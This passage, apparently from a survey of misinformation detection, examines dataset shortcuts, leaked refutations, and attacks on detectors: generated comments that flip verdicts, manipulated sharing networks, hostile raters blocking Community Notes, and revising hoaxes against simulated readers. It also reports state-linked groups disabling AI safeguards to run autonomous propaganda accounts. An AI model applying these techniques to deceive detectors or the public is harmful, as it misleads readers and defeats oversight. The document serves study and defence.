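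Merging data from several sources can also create a shortcut. Twitter16's creators balanced its classes by adding tweets from earlier collections and from news accounts. All the tweets they took from Zubiaga and colleagues' study of nine events are labelled "true". According to Wu and Hooi, reactions to these tweets spanned about 185 hours on average, compared with 567 to 1,215 hours for tweets from the other sources. A detector could learn this difference between sources instead of a difference in how true and false stories spread.

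Wu and Hooi checked this with a classifier that received only the number of reactions to each post and how long they continued. All the test posts concerned new events. With four classes of nearly equal size, guessing would give an accuracy of about 25%.

| Dataset | Two numbers only | Best existing detector |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 44.2% | 42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 55.6% | 44.3% |
| PHEME | 26.9% | 43.4% |

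Volume and duration beat every existing detector in the comparison on the merged datasets but were almost useless on PHEME, which comes from a single source. If they were general signs of truth, they should have helped on PHEME too.

Thread size varies greatly even within one platform. Two collections from Weibo, both taking their false rumours from the platform's fact-checking service, average 804 and 62 comments per post. A size threshold learned on one would be of little use on the other. The difference in size between rumours and true stories also depends on which true stories the researchers choose for comparison. *Towards Detecting Rumours in Social Media* took both rumours and non-rumours from widely shared posts about the same unfolding events, and found that non-rumours often drew as many replies as rumours.

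### Replies written after the verdict

Finished threads often include replies in which users post a refutation from a fact-checker or an official. A detector can learn to identify false rumours by recognising these replies, but it will then classify the rumours accurately too late to be useful.

Mu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, trained a transformer on the comments from the two Weibo collections, without the source posts. Its accuracy reached 93.8% on one collection and 94.4% on the other. Words such as "false", "truth" and "really?" were typical of comments on false rumours, while comments on the other posts contained more words about daily life.

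Some of these words may come from early doubters, since people also write "really?" before anyone has established the facts. The study did not separate comments posted before a debunking from later ones. But the Weibo service had refuted every false rumour in the data, so the threads could easily include refutations.

Detectors can exploit this leak even on new events, platforms or periods, because people repeat official refutations everywhere. The shortcut fails only when the detector has to decide before a refutation exists. A test for shortcuts therefore has to match the kind of story the detector will face and include only the reactions available when it has to decide.

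Data on how posts are shared can have the same problem. *A Kernel of Truth* (2020) predicts whether a rumour is true from how it is shared, using the cascades collected by Vosoughi and colleagues. The paper acknowledges that the dataset includes only cascades that referred directly to a published fact-check, and that such data are not ideal for evaluating real-time detection because somebody had already announced whether each rumour was true.

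### Doubt that follows surprise

People doubt surprising claims, and false stories are often surprising. A detector can therefore learn to treat doubt as a sign of falsehood even if the doubters cannot tell true stories from false ones.

Suppose that 80% of the false stories in a dataset are surprising, but only 20% of the true ones. Readers express doubt about 40% of surprising stories and 5% of unsurprising ones, whether or not they are true. Overall, doubt appears under 33% of the false stories (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%) and 12% of the true ones (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%). The resulting likelihood ratio of 2.75 raises the probability that a story is false from 50% to 73%. Among equally surprising stories, however, the ratio is 1. If a detector trained on this dataset is used on breaking news, where most true stories are also surprising, doubt no longer helps, and the detector will wrongly reject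 many true reports.

Real readers sometimes know more than this, as Chloe did about the harbour bridge. But the choice of true stories in a dataset can easily make readers' doubt seem more useful for detection than it is. In the Weibo collections, the true posts come from mainstream news accounts, so the detector is separating rumours that somebody considered worth refuting from ordinary news. Such a detector would fail on cases like the surprising but true report about yogurt, which dEFEND rejected after real users expressed disbelief.

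Jokes add to the problem. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Detect Rumors on Social Media?* (2024), a language model took comments such as "Weigh it" and "Samsung has to count first!" as signs of doubt. A fairer test would compare replies to true and false stories that are similarly surprising.

### How far scores fall

Three studies trained Bi-GCN on Twitter15 and tested it under different conditions. Mu, Song and colleagues sorted the posts by date and used the latest 20% for testing. Wu and Hooi kept all posts about the same event together, in either the training set or the test set. Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models*, tested Bi-GCN on PHEME and on COVID-RV, a new collection of Twitter conversations about pandemic rumours.

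| Test data | Accuracy of Bi-GCN |
|---|---|
| Randomly selected Twitter15 posts | 0.838 |
| Latest Twitter15 posts | 0.415 |
| Twitter15 posts about new events | 0.428 |
| PHEME | 0.179 |
| COVID-RV | 0.123 |

The last two figures partly reflect differences in the labels. Most PHEME threads are non-rumours, whereas Twitter15's classes are equal in size. COVID-RV contains only true and false rumours, so any answer of "unverified" or "non-rumour" is wrong. But accuracy falls by about half even in the fairer comparisons within Twitter15.

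The other seven detectors that Wu and Hooi tested also did much worse on new events. The highest accuracy fell from 89.2% to 42.8% on Twitter15, from 90.2% to 44.3% on Twitter16 and from 69.2% to 43.4% on PHEME. Journalists had labelled PHEME's posts individually, which may be why its scores were less inflated.

Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras found that the effect of time also depends on the dataset. On a two-class version of the task, BERT's macro F1 fell from 0.879 to 0.529 on Twitter15 and from 0.915 to 0.472 on Twitter16, about what guessing would give. It fell less on PHEME, from 0.848 to 0.737, and on Weibo, from 0.912 to 0.875. The two Twitter collections are much smaller, and a few large events dominate them.

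Shortcuts can also change which detector looks best. In tests by Kochkina and colleagues, a simple network called branchLSTM was the least accurate of five detectors on Twitter15 itself, at 0.591, and Bi-GCN was the most accurate, at 0.886. On PHEME, the same branchLSTM model came first with 0.251, and Bi-GCN fell to 0.179. The PHEME scores are all poor, but the reversal suggests that some of Bi-GCN's lead came from learning more of Twitter15's peculiarities.

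The study also compared the vocabularies of the training and test data, using the divergence measure that GenFEND uses to compare comments. Across 13 pairings, accuracy tended to be lower when the divergence was larger (correlation −0.76). Unfamiliar words probably explain part of the decline, although the pairings also differed in period, class sizes and method of collection. *True or False* (2021) found that BERT models trained on one of five datasets generally did worse than random prediction on the others. A model trained on Twitter16 did best on Twitter15, presumably because the two cover similar subjects.

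### Recent tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms the problem in newer systems. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on 16 datasets by varying how a text feature correlated with the label. In one version, most false posts in the training data had a negative tone and most true posts a positive one, and the test data reversed this. On PHEME, the text classifier DeBERTa had an accuracy of 31.0%, compared with 89.7% after training on a random sample of the same size. Accuracy so far below 50% means that it relied heavily on tone.

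In a further experiment, a language model rewrote the posts to add patterns that a detector could use as shortcuts. When the pattern was a formal or informal tone, DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.7%. The language model Mistral stayed at about 54%. It could not learn the pattern because it was not trained on labelled posts, but it was not very accurate to begin with. These figures measure how far a detector depends on a shortcut. They do not predict its accuracy in ordinary use, where the relationship between tone and truth would rarely reverse completely. The percentages also imply that the PHEME test set held only a few dozen posts.

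Detectors designed for new subjects reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. DAUD, which writes profiles of individual users, still did much worse on subjects for which it had no labelled articles. Yang and colleagues rely on people who react to news on both the old subjects and the new one, because these people's habits link the two. That link would be weaker if a new crisis drew in people who had never commented on the old subjects.

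### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Putting all the posts about an event in either the training set or the test set prevents a detector from scoring well by memorising names. Other artefacts remain, as Wu and Hooi showed by testing their two-number classifier on new events. Splitting by event can also make results unstable when a collection covers few events. In Wu and Hooi's sample of PHEME, the five largest events supply 96% of the posts, so the result depends greatly on which of them the researchers hold back for testing.

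Splitting the data by date is closer to real use, because a detector always learns from past posts. But in Twitter16 and Weibo, the rumours and non-rumours come from periods that do not overlap, so sorting all the posts together could leave only one class in the test data. Mu and colleagues therefore sorted each class separately. This keeps both classes in the test set, but they still come from different periods. A single split also tests the detector on only one later period. On the newer Weibo collection, Mu, Song and colleagues' transformer was 85.0% accurate when trained on old posts and tested on new ones, but 94.0% accurate when trained on new posts and tested on old ones.

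Using only replies posted within a fixed time limit helps keep out late refutations. The median false rumour in PHEME took over 14 hours to resolve, so a one-hour limit would exclude most refutations. The limit should ideally run from when the rumour first appears, because the first reply to a reposted hoax may already link to a fact-check. A celebrity's post also gets far more replies in an hour than an unknown user's, so thread size can still be a shortcut.

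Some studies instead use the first 10% or 30% of reactions. This is a poor substitute for a deadline, because nobody can identify the first 10% until the thread has finished, and 10% of a very large thread may cover many hours. *SMSD* (2026), which identifies users who spread misinformation, is stricter. It divides the data into ten consecutive time slots and recalculates every feature using only what was available by the end of each slot. A rumour detector could do the same with likes, follower counts and user histories, which often date from the day of collection and may reflect later events.

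Evidence from outside the thread needs a cut-off date too. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) dated the web pages supplied with claims in a fact-checking dataset. A language model judged 78.2% of the claims correctly using only pages that existed when the claim appeared, and 84.4% using all the pages. They attribute 3.1 points of the difference (6.3 points before rounding) to hindsight, and part of the rest to the earlier set containing fewer pages. The difference was negligible in a second dataset, where few pages were newer than the claims.

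Even a perfect cut-off does not settle which label was right at the time. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that the coronavirus was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim as false, then allowed them again in May 2021 because the laboratory-leak hypothesis had begun to attract serious attention. A detector trained on the earlier verdict would learn to treat the claim as definitely false, although the evidence no longer supported that certainty.

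Entity bias means judging a story by the people, places and organisations it names. Researchers can remove it by replacing names with neutral markers. Lu and Setiawan did this to 2,554 claims and asked a language model to judge them from memory. The share of supported claims it accepted (its recall) fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because most of the claims were false and the model rejected more claims of every kind. Lu and Setiawan interpret the drop in recall as a sign that the names had helped the model remember how the stories turned out.

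Masking names can stop a detector from learning to treat "paul walker" as a sign that a story is true, but it also removes facts that a well-informed reader would need to check the story. One claim was that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19. After masking, the claim was only that some country had developed a vaccine against something unnamed, which nobody could verify, and the model's estimated probability that it was true fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

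Other remedies change what the detector learns from. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan and colleagues add paraphrases, factual summaries and neutral-toned versions to the training data. This made detectors more robust to rewritten posts, but it does not correct a dataset in which every story about one person has the same label. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (2025) trains a separate representation of the social context for each period and uses the sequence to predict the next one. That may help with gradual change, but a sudden event such as an earthquake has no earlier trend to extend.

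Wu and Hooi's own method adds information about the account that published a post, which it learns from the account's other posts. On new events, it beat the best earlier detector by 19 percentage points on Twitter15 and 21 on Twitter16, but by only 3 on PHEME. Most accounts in Twitter15 have posts with only one label, so the method may have partly learned which accounts the collectors used for each label. An account's record can be a valid signal, but a detector can't use it to judge a post by an eyewitness who has never posted before.

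A few labelled examples from a new event can also raise accuracy. When Kochkina and colleagues added three conversations about each pandemic claim to the training data, BERT's accuracy on COVID-RV rose from 0.03 to 0.60, but the claims were then no longer new to the model. It correctly labelled 98% of the conversations about false claims and only 16% of those about true ones, so it had mostly learned to label conversations as false.

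### What simulated comments remove and add

Simulated comments avoid some of these shortcuts. GenFEND has a language model write thirty comments on every story from the story alone, so a detector cannot infer the label from thread size or popularity. The comments also cannot include a later refutation unless it was in the model's training data.

That exception matters for old datasets. No cut-off on real replies will prevent such contamination, and splitting the stories by date does not help if the language model is newer than all of them. Systems that learn from real threads can reintroduce the leak in another way. StruSP trains on real reply trees, so if these include late refutations, it may learn to add refutations to posts that resemble past hoaxes. Training it only on replies from the first hour would reduce this risk.

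A model's refusals can also become a shortcut. In *Truth over Tricks*, Meta's Llama 3 often refused to rewrite false posts in the voice of someone of a given age or gender, because the text contained misinformation. If a comment generator did the same, the classifier could use an empty comment as a sign that the generator had judged the story false. This could work well on familiar hoaxes and poorly on new ones.

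A language model may also write sceptical comments about certain topics whether or not the stories are true. Suppose it doubts 60% of vaccine stories and 20% of sports stories. If the training data contain mostly false vaccine stories and mostly true sports stories, a classifier will learn to treat simulated doubt as a sign of falsehood. Because that doubt reflects the topic, the classifier will wrongly reject many true reports about a new vaccine. Real commenters can have the same bias, but they differ from one another and some have relevant experience, whereas one model may produce the same bias in every persona.

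Researchers could test for this by comparing simulated comments on true and false stories that cover the same topic and were published after the model's training ended. If the comments reflected only the topic, doubt would be equally common under true and false vaccine stories. Researchers could also train the classifier on data in which most vaccine stories are false and test it on data in which most are true. If its accuracy fell sharply, it would mainly have been using the simulated comments to identify each story's topic.

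## How crowd signals are manipulated and defended

Detectors learn shortcuts by accident, but people also try to mislead them. Manipulating a crowd signal means changing the reactions to a story but not the story itself. Almost anyone can try this, because commenting on or sharing an article requires only an account.

People manipulate crowd signals for different reasons. Somebody who wants a false story to pass as true might fill the thread with calm, approving comments, or get accounts with good reputations to share it. Somebody who wants a true story to look false can post doubts and invented corrections, hoping that a platform will remove the story. Others may want readers to believe that a consensus exists. The Nomad Today reported an example from a Cardiff University study, in which the Russian site inoSMI turned a reader's comment on an article in The Times into the headline "British: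 Putin realised that NATO will not fight for Ukraine". Some of the comments in the study may have come from genuine readers, but the data contained signs of coordination.

Manipulation changes how often a reaction appears under true and false stories. Suppose 50% of false stories and 5% of true ones naturally draw a denial, so a denial has a likelihood ratio of 10. If somebody then plants denials under a random 20% of true stories, 24% of true stories will have one, and the ratio will fall to about 2. If true and false stories are equally common, a detector that still uses the old ratio will calculate a 91% probability that a story with a denial is false, when the correct probability is about 68%.

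### Comments written to fool a detector

In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) trained a program to write comments that push a detector towards a chosen verdict. The training rewarded comments for reading naturally, for keeping to the article's subject and for producing that verdict. They tested the program on GossipCop and PHEME against five detectors that use comments, including dEFEND. On average, it succeeded 94% of the time when the aim was a verdict of "real" and 93.5% when the aim was "fake". When the attacker had trained the program against a different detector and did not know the target's design, it still obtained a verdict of "real" about 90% of the time.

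The success rate includes the many articles that a detector labels "real" anyway. On GossipCop, comments from a version of the program that had not been trained to attack still led to a "real" label 43% of the time. The detectors were also fairly weak, with accuracies between 61% and 78%, and the main tests used articles that had no comments yet. Le and colleagues assumed that the attacker and the platform had trained their models on the same data, which is plausible for public collections but less so for a platform's private ones.

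Existing comments gave little protection. On GossipCop, the program succeeded at least 80% of the time when it increased an article's comments by 40%, for example by adding eight to an article with twenty.

In one example, a detector had correctly labelled a Guardian article as real. Adding the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago" changed the verdict to fake. The comment does not deny the story or give any reason to doubt it, so the attack probably worked by exploiting a word pattern the detector had learned from its training data.

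Le and colleagues also tried to filter out hostile comments. A filter for misspellings and irrelevant remarks stopped many cruder attacks but was less effective against their own comment-writing program. The spelling check alone removed about a third of the genuine comments in the test. A classifier trained to recognise the program's comments caught about 70% of them but also flagged about 30% of the human ones. If 10 of the 100 comments under an article were hostile, this classifier would remove 7 of them along with 27 of the 90 genuine ones, and the platform would lose much of the crowd signal it was trying to protect.

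### Changing who appears to share a story

Some detectors build a network linking users to the stories they have shared, and judge a story partly by what else its sharers have shared. A story therefore looks more reliable if its sharers mostly share real news. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) simulates an attacker who exploits this by controlling some of the accounts. The attacker could make these accounts share more stories but could not alter an article or delete an earlier share. Some of the accounts were cheap bots with almost no history, some were partly automated, and some belonged to paid workers with long records of sharing real news.

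The table shows the percentage of target stories that three types of graph network misclassified after the attack. In these tests, the accounts had already shared the target story, and the attacker changed only what else they shared.

| Detector | PolitiFact, fake stories | PolitiFact, real stories | GossipCop, fake stories | GossipCop, real stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 92% | 31% | 64% | 89% |
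| GAT | 33% | 22% | 21% | 18% |
| GraphSAGE | 28% | 19% | 36% | 28% |

GCN, the type of neural network Bi-GCN is based on, was the easiest to fool in every column. It averages information from a story's neighbours in the graph, so a few new links can shift that average considerably. GAT instead learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The attack may explain little of the lower figures in the table, because they seem to include stories that the detectors would have misjudged anyway, and the detectors were only 80% to 88% accurate before the attack. The PolitiFact test also had only 62 target stories.

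Attacks were much less effective on popular stories. In a smaller attack on fake PolitiFact stories, GCN misclassified 30% of those with fewer than ten shares but only 6% of those with at least a hundred. A few added reactions have more effect when there are few genuine ones, so a detector is probably easiest to mislead in the first minutes after a story appears.

Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms monitor accounts with good records as closely as suspected bots, and look at what else the accounts sharing a story are doing. They also suggest using several different detectors, since none of the three networks was robust in every test.

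### Training detectors on hostile comments

Training a detector on hostile comments can also teach it to withstand them. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2026) had three language models write comments that distorted the facts, used confused logic, or tried to manipulate readers' emotions.

The training adapts to the detector's weaknesses. After each round, the program tests the detector on each kind of comment separately and calculates a vulnerability score:

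s = −a × log q − (1 − a) × log(1 − q)

Here a is the proportion of stories the detector classifies correctly, and q is the probability it typically gives to the right answer. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.33. If a is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the score rises to 0.69. The program then sets each kind's share of the hostile comments in the next round:

share = (s + 1) / Σ (s + 1)

With scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the three kinds would make up 29%, 33% and 38% of the comments, so the detector would be trained somewhat more on the kind that most often misleads it.

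Tong and colleagues tested CogniDir on two Weibo collections and on RumourEval-19, a later edition of the RumourEval contest data. They also trained existing detectors on hostile comments for comparison. The table shows F1 scores.

| Dataset | Detector | No attack | Under attack | Under attack, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | dEFEND | 0.902 | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| Weibo16 | GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.867 |
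| Weibo16 | CogniDir | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |
| Weibo20 | dEFEND | 0.884 | 0.557 | 0.585 |
| Weibo20 | GenFEND | 0.892 | 0.640 | 0.761 |
| Weibo20 | CogniDir | 0.936 | 0.728 | 0.947 |
| RumourEval-19 | dEFEND | 0.648 | 0.407 | 0.687 |
| RumourEval-19 | GenFEND | 0.662 | 0.456 | 0.606 |
| RumourEval-19 | CogniDir | 0.822 | 0.552 | 0.812 |

Hostile comments lowered every detector's score, and some language models that gave verdicts directly did even worse. Training on such comments nearly restored CogniDir's original performance. On Weibo20, CogniDir then scored slightly higher under attack than it had without one, as dEFEND did on RumourEval-19.

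These two differences amount to only two or three test stories, so they may be due to chance. But comments written to mislead will tend to suggest the wrong answer, and a detector could learn to interpret them in reverse. That would be another shortcut, and it would fail once attackers mixed in comments that suggested the right one.

Emotional manipulation was the most effective kind of attack, with an average success rate of 28.3%, compared with 24.1% for confused logic and 20.6% for distorted facts. The average over all three kinds was 14.5% even with no hostile comments, so the measure evidently includes some of the detector's ordinary errors. After training, the average fell to 11.6%.

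The same three language models wrote the hostile comments for training and testing. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that these comments cannot fully represent those on real platforms, and that their study did not exhaustively test comments from other models. An attacker who knew about the training could look for a fourth kind of comment.

### Coordinated accounts on real platforms

Organised commenting is common enough to matter outside the laboratory. European public broadcasters examined at least 17.5 million comments left on their social-media accounts, mainly on Instagram, between April 2025 and March 2026 (Eurovision News Spotlight, *Manufactured debate*, 2026). Under one post by the German news programme Tagesschau, more than 200 accounts left the same comment, hoping Iran would punish its protesters harshly, and over 190 of these comments appeared within a minute. Under a post by another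 German broadcaster, ZDFheute, 153 of the 414 comments were an identical call to violence.

For every 100 other comments, the ZDFheute post had 59 copies of this message, well above the 40 that Le and colleagues' program needed to fool a detector. The comparison is loose, because nobody designed these comments to fool a detector, and a simple filter could remove identical text. But the post shows that attackers can add comments to real threads in the proportions researchers have tested.

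Coordination does not prove that accounts are fake. The largest network in the investigation supported the exiled Iranian opposition figure Reza Pahlavi, and most of the broadcasters that found it thought the majority of its accounts belonged to real people. Many of these people posted near-identical text, probably distributed through messaging apps. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that users can also behave alike without coordinating. A platform has to distinguish activists from bots before it bans anyone. The distinction matters less for a detector, because two hundred people who paste the same message provide little more independent judgement than one.

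The broadcasters did not establish who was behind the networks, and coordinated comments do not require a language model. In March 2025, for example, DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign sows anti-Europe division in Moldova* described thousands of coordinated comments from fake Facebook accounts without attributing them to AI. Other investigations have directly documented the use of language models:

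- **June 2025.** OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reported that a group with probable links to Iran had used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments in English and Spanish. Accounts posing as local residents then posted them on X. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported that Chinese propagandists had also used ChatGPT for posts and comments, and even for performance reviews of this work.
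- **September 2026.** The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarised an investigation into groups in China, Iran and Israel that had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous accounts. US officials told The New York Times that AI agents had handled every stage of the campaigns, from creating the accounts to coordinating their messages. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally prevent this.
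- **October 2026.** OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) listed mass commenting among the activities of another Iranian operation.

By 2026, people no longer had to direct each step of a campaign, but a large number of accounts does not imply a large effect. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) studied 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X that published 495 million posts in about two years. As its title indicates, much of this activity was unsophisticated and directed at other accounts in the same population. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) argues that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

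Counting accounts can also greatly overstate the number of independent participants on social networks built for AI agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that one person controlled four accounts that had written 32.4% of all comments on Moltbook, one such network. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same message posted there 2,411 times under 136 different names.

Some of the most worrying forms of manipulation are still forecasts. Bouleimen and colleagues warn that coordinated "AI swarms" could create an artificial consensus, because people often fail to recognise generated conversations. *TeleTwin* (2026) explains that such groups would be hard to find because many detection methods look for accounts that post the same text, and a language model can easily paraphrase or translate each message. In an earlier simulation that *TeleTwin* cites, detectors trained on older bots became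 less accurate when language models ran the accounts. Platforms can still look for shared links or suspicious timing, though an operator could vary these too.

The documented campaigns seem to have targeted readers. There is little public evidence that anyone has deliberately used comments to change an automated verdict on a real platform, although a campaign aimed at readers could change one by accident.

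### How Community Notes handles one-sided crowds

Filtering out hostile accounts is difficult, so a platform may do better to combine people's judgements in a way that gives a one-sided group less influence. Community Notes on X attempts this. Volunteers write notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then determines whether X displays the note. Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm in the United States.

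Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the model behind it:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The overall mean μ reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful. The rater term i_u measures how lenient the rater is, and the note term i_n measures how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n. It raises the predicted rating if the two have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

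The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from the ratings alone. It finds the values that best predict those ratings, so people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. In the basic version, X publishes a note only if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose μ is 0.17, as in X's full data, and all raters are of average leniency, with i_u = 0 and viewpoints of either +1 or −1. Ninety raters with viewpoint +1 call a note helpful, and ten with viewpoint −1 call it unhelpful. The average rating is 0.9, but the model can explain it with a helpfulness of only 0.33 and a viewpoint of 0.5:

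- rating by the +1 group: 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1
- rating by the −1 group: 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 = 0

X would not publish this note, even if a thousand more raters with viewpoint +1 found it helpful. Suppose another note has the same average of 0.9, but because 90% of the raters on each side find it helpful. These ratings don't depend on the raters' viewpoints, so the model gives the note a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.73, and X publishes it.

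The real calculation also penalises large values, and the penalty is heavier for helpfulness than for viewpoint, so when either could explain why people liked a note, the algorithm tends to attribute their approval to a shared viewpoint. This makes it hard for one side to get a note published on its own, but it also blocks some good notes.

### Biased and hostile raters

Truong and colleagues tested X's open-source code on simulated ratings, so they knew how helpful each note really was. Under ideal conditions, in which 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

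Real volunteers rate only a small fraction of the notes, so a more realistic simulation had 10,750 raters give 20,000 notes an average of about 92 ratings each. Even with honest, unpolarised raters, the algorithm failed to publish roughly 30% to 40% of the helpful notes. The share rose above 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful by the algorithm's own standard.

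The researchers then added hostile raters, who marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes, even though the hostile raters had not coordinated. X has a filter that removes raters whose ratings match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. It removed most hostile raters while they were fairly rare, but a larger group changed the final decisions, so its ratings no longer stood out.

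Hostile raters could also target notes with one viewpoint. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they blocked every helpful note with that viewpoint and left the others almost unaffected. A hostile share of between 5% and 19% was enough to block 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate. Blocking a note is easier than getting one published because a note needs support from both sides, and a hostile group only has to prevent this.

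On X, 12% of the raters in the data would be about 138,000 accounts. A much smaller group could supply many of the ratings on a few chosen notes, because the average note has only about 71 ratings. The simulations spread hostile raters over the notes at random, so they do not show how well such a concentrated attack would work.

The researchers also assumed that hostile raters could recognise a helpful note, which probably makes the attacks look somewhat stronger than they would be. But the test also favoured the algorithm, because the simulated raters followed its own model of how people rate notes, whereas real people's disagreements do not all fit on a single scale.

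A platform might be able to detect a targeted attack by watching for a sharp drop in the share of the targeted side's notes that the algorithm publishes. In the simulations, this share fell from about 20% to about 1%. However, the platform would need a reliable way to tell which notes belonged to the targeted side, and the algorithm's own estimates of viewpoint became less accurate under attack.

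### Whether notes slow the spread of false posts

Some studies suggest that people engage with and share misleading posts less once a note appears on them. Truong and colleagues call the consensus on this weak, especially for the early stage of a post's spread and for posts by influential users.

Notes often arrive too late to affect that early stage. Between January 2021 and January 2025, X published only 8.3% of all submitted notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. In the breaking-news events that Zubiaga and colleagues studied, the burst of sharing faded in less than 20 minutes. Another study that Truong and colleagues cite found that 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never had those notes shown to users. Even a note that reduces further sharing of a post can prevent only a small part of its total spread.

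A detector could use a published note as evidence that a post is false, but the absence of a note is only weak evidence that the post is true. Suppose 10% of false posts and 1% of true ones receive a published note. A note then has a likelihood ratio of 10, while the lack of one has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. If a post were equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the lack of a note would lower its probability of being false from 50% to about 48%.

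### Writing a story for the simulator

Simulated reactions are safer than any of these signals if the system generates every comment from the story alone, because outsiders cannot post in the conversation. But StruSP extends threads that real people have started, so hostile replies could influence the ones it adds. AVOID builds its personas from earlier comments, some of which could be planted. GenFEND can use real comments alongside its generated ones, which may be why its F1 on Weibo16 fell from 0.915 to 0.578 when Tong and colleagues attacked it.

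Even a completely closed system takes the story as input, which its author controls. An author with a similar language model could simulate the reactions before publication and revise the story until few simulated readers doubted it. Authors can't test drafts on a real crowd in this way. Since one model generates all the reactions, wording that convinces one simulated reader may well convince the rest.

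Nobody appears to have published a test of this attack on a detector that generates comments. The closest evidence comes from detectors that judge the article's text. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model rewrite articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing the facts. The rewrites considerably reduced the performance of several detectors, which tended to classify neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake. A false story could therefore be more likely to pass as real if it is written in a neutral tone.

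Simulated readers are probably vulnerable to similar changes, because their comments depend on the same text. AlDahoul and colleagues found that most of the models they tested reacted very differently to false headlines once they were labelled as false. An author cannot add a label to the detector's prompt, but can write in the article that officials have confirmed the story. It is an open question whether this would make simulated readers less sceptical.

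Tahmasebi and colleagues defend their detector by rewriting every article in a neutral tone before the detector judges it, and by training it on articles rewritten in the same way. A system that generates comments could also rewrite the article first. But rewriting would lose any useful information in the original tone, and it would leave in a false claim of official confirmation.

Someone writing a hoax also has to keep it interesting to real people. If false stories spread partly because they are novel and surprising, a version bland enough to satisfy thirty simulated readers may attract fewer people. Researchers could measure this effect by rewriting false stories until the simulated readers stopped doubting them, then asking people whether they would still share the rewritten stories.

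## Language models that judge claims from comment threads

Most of the detectors that hostile comments can mislead are classifiers trained on labelled threads. A general-purpose language model can also judge a claim without this training. A programmer or chatbot user gives it a post and the replies and asks whether the post is true.

The program combines the post, the replies and the question into one text, leaving out any replies that exceed the model's input limit. The model then calculates the probability of each possible continuation, and the verdict is usually "true" or "false", whichever is more probable. Any reply included can change these probabilities. The model receives a link to a document, agreement from many people and a sarcastic remark all as text, and the procedure does not specify how much weight to give each.

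### Facts, votes and tone

A reply can affect the model's verdict in three ways. It can supply checkable evidence, such as a document or a first-hand observation. It can count as a vote for or against the claim. Its tone, such as mockery or alarm, can be a cue to whether the claim is true.

Suppose someone posts, "Eastfield pool failed its safety inspection and shuts on Monday." Nine people reply angrily that they have heard the same thing, but all of them got it from one screenshot in a parents' group. A tenth calmly links to the council's online inspection record, dated that morning, which shows that the pool passed.

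The votes favour the claim nine to one. The tone also favours it, since people are angry with the council and nobody mocks the post. Only the record indicates that the claim is false.

Counting the nine replies separately can reverse a model's verdict even if it gives the record the right weight. Suppose the claim is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, and a supporting reply is half as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Suppose also that such a record is 100 times as likely to appear if the claim is false. The nine replies share one source, so together they should count as about one reply. The odds that the claim is false are then 100 × 1/2, or 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. If the model treats the replies as independent, the odds are 100 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.2 to 1, a probability of only 16%.

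Votes and tone help a model judge a claim only if people tend to react differently to true and false claims. A record linked in a comment is equally accurate however many commenters are wrong, but the model has to open the link to use it. Without web access, the model has only the web address and one user's description of the page, which could be deliberately false.

### Tests with complete threads

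*Can Large Language Models Detect Rumors on Social Media?* tested GPT-3.5 on stories from Twitter and Weibo. When the researchers simply asked for a verdict based on the comments, the model tended to answer "fake" unless the comments clearly confirmed the story. For example, commenters on a true report of a 47-vehicle pile-up on a Chinese motorway wrote "How scary!" and asked why the road had been open in fog, and the model labelled the report fake. When the researchers then prompted it to look for rebuttals or conflicts in the comments and judge the story accordingly, it found none and labelled the report real.

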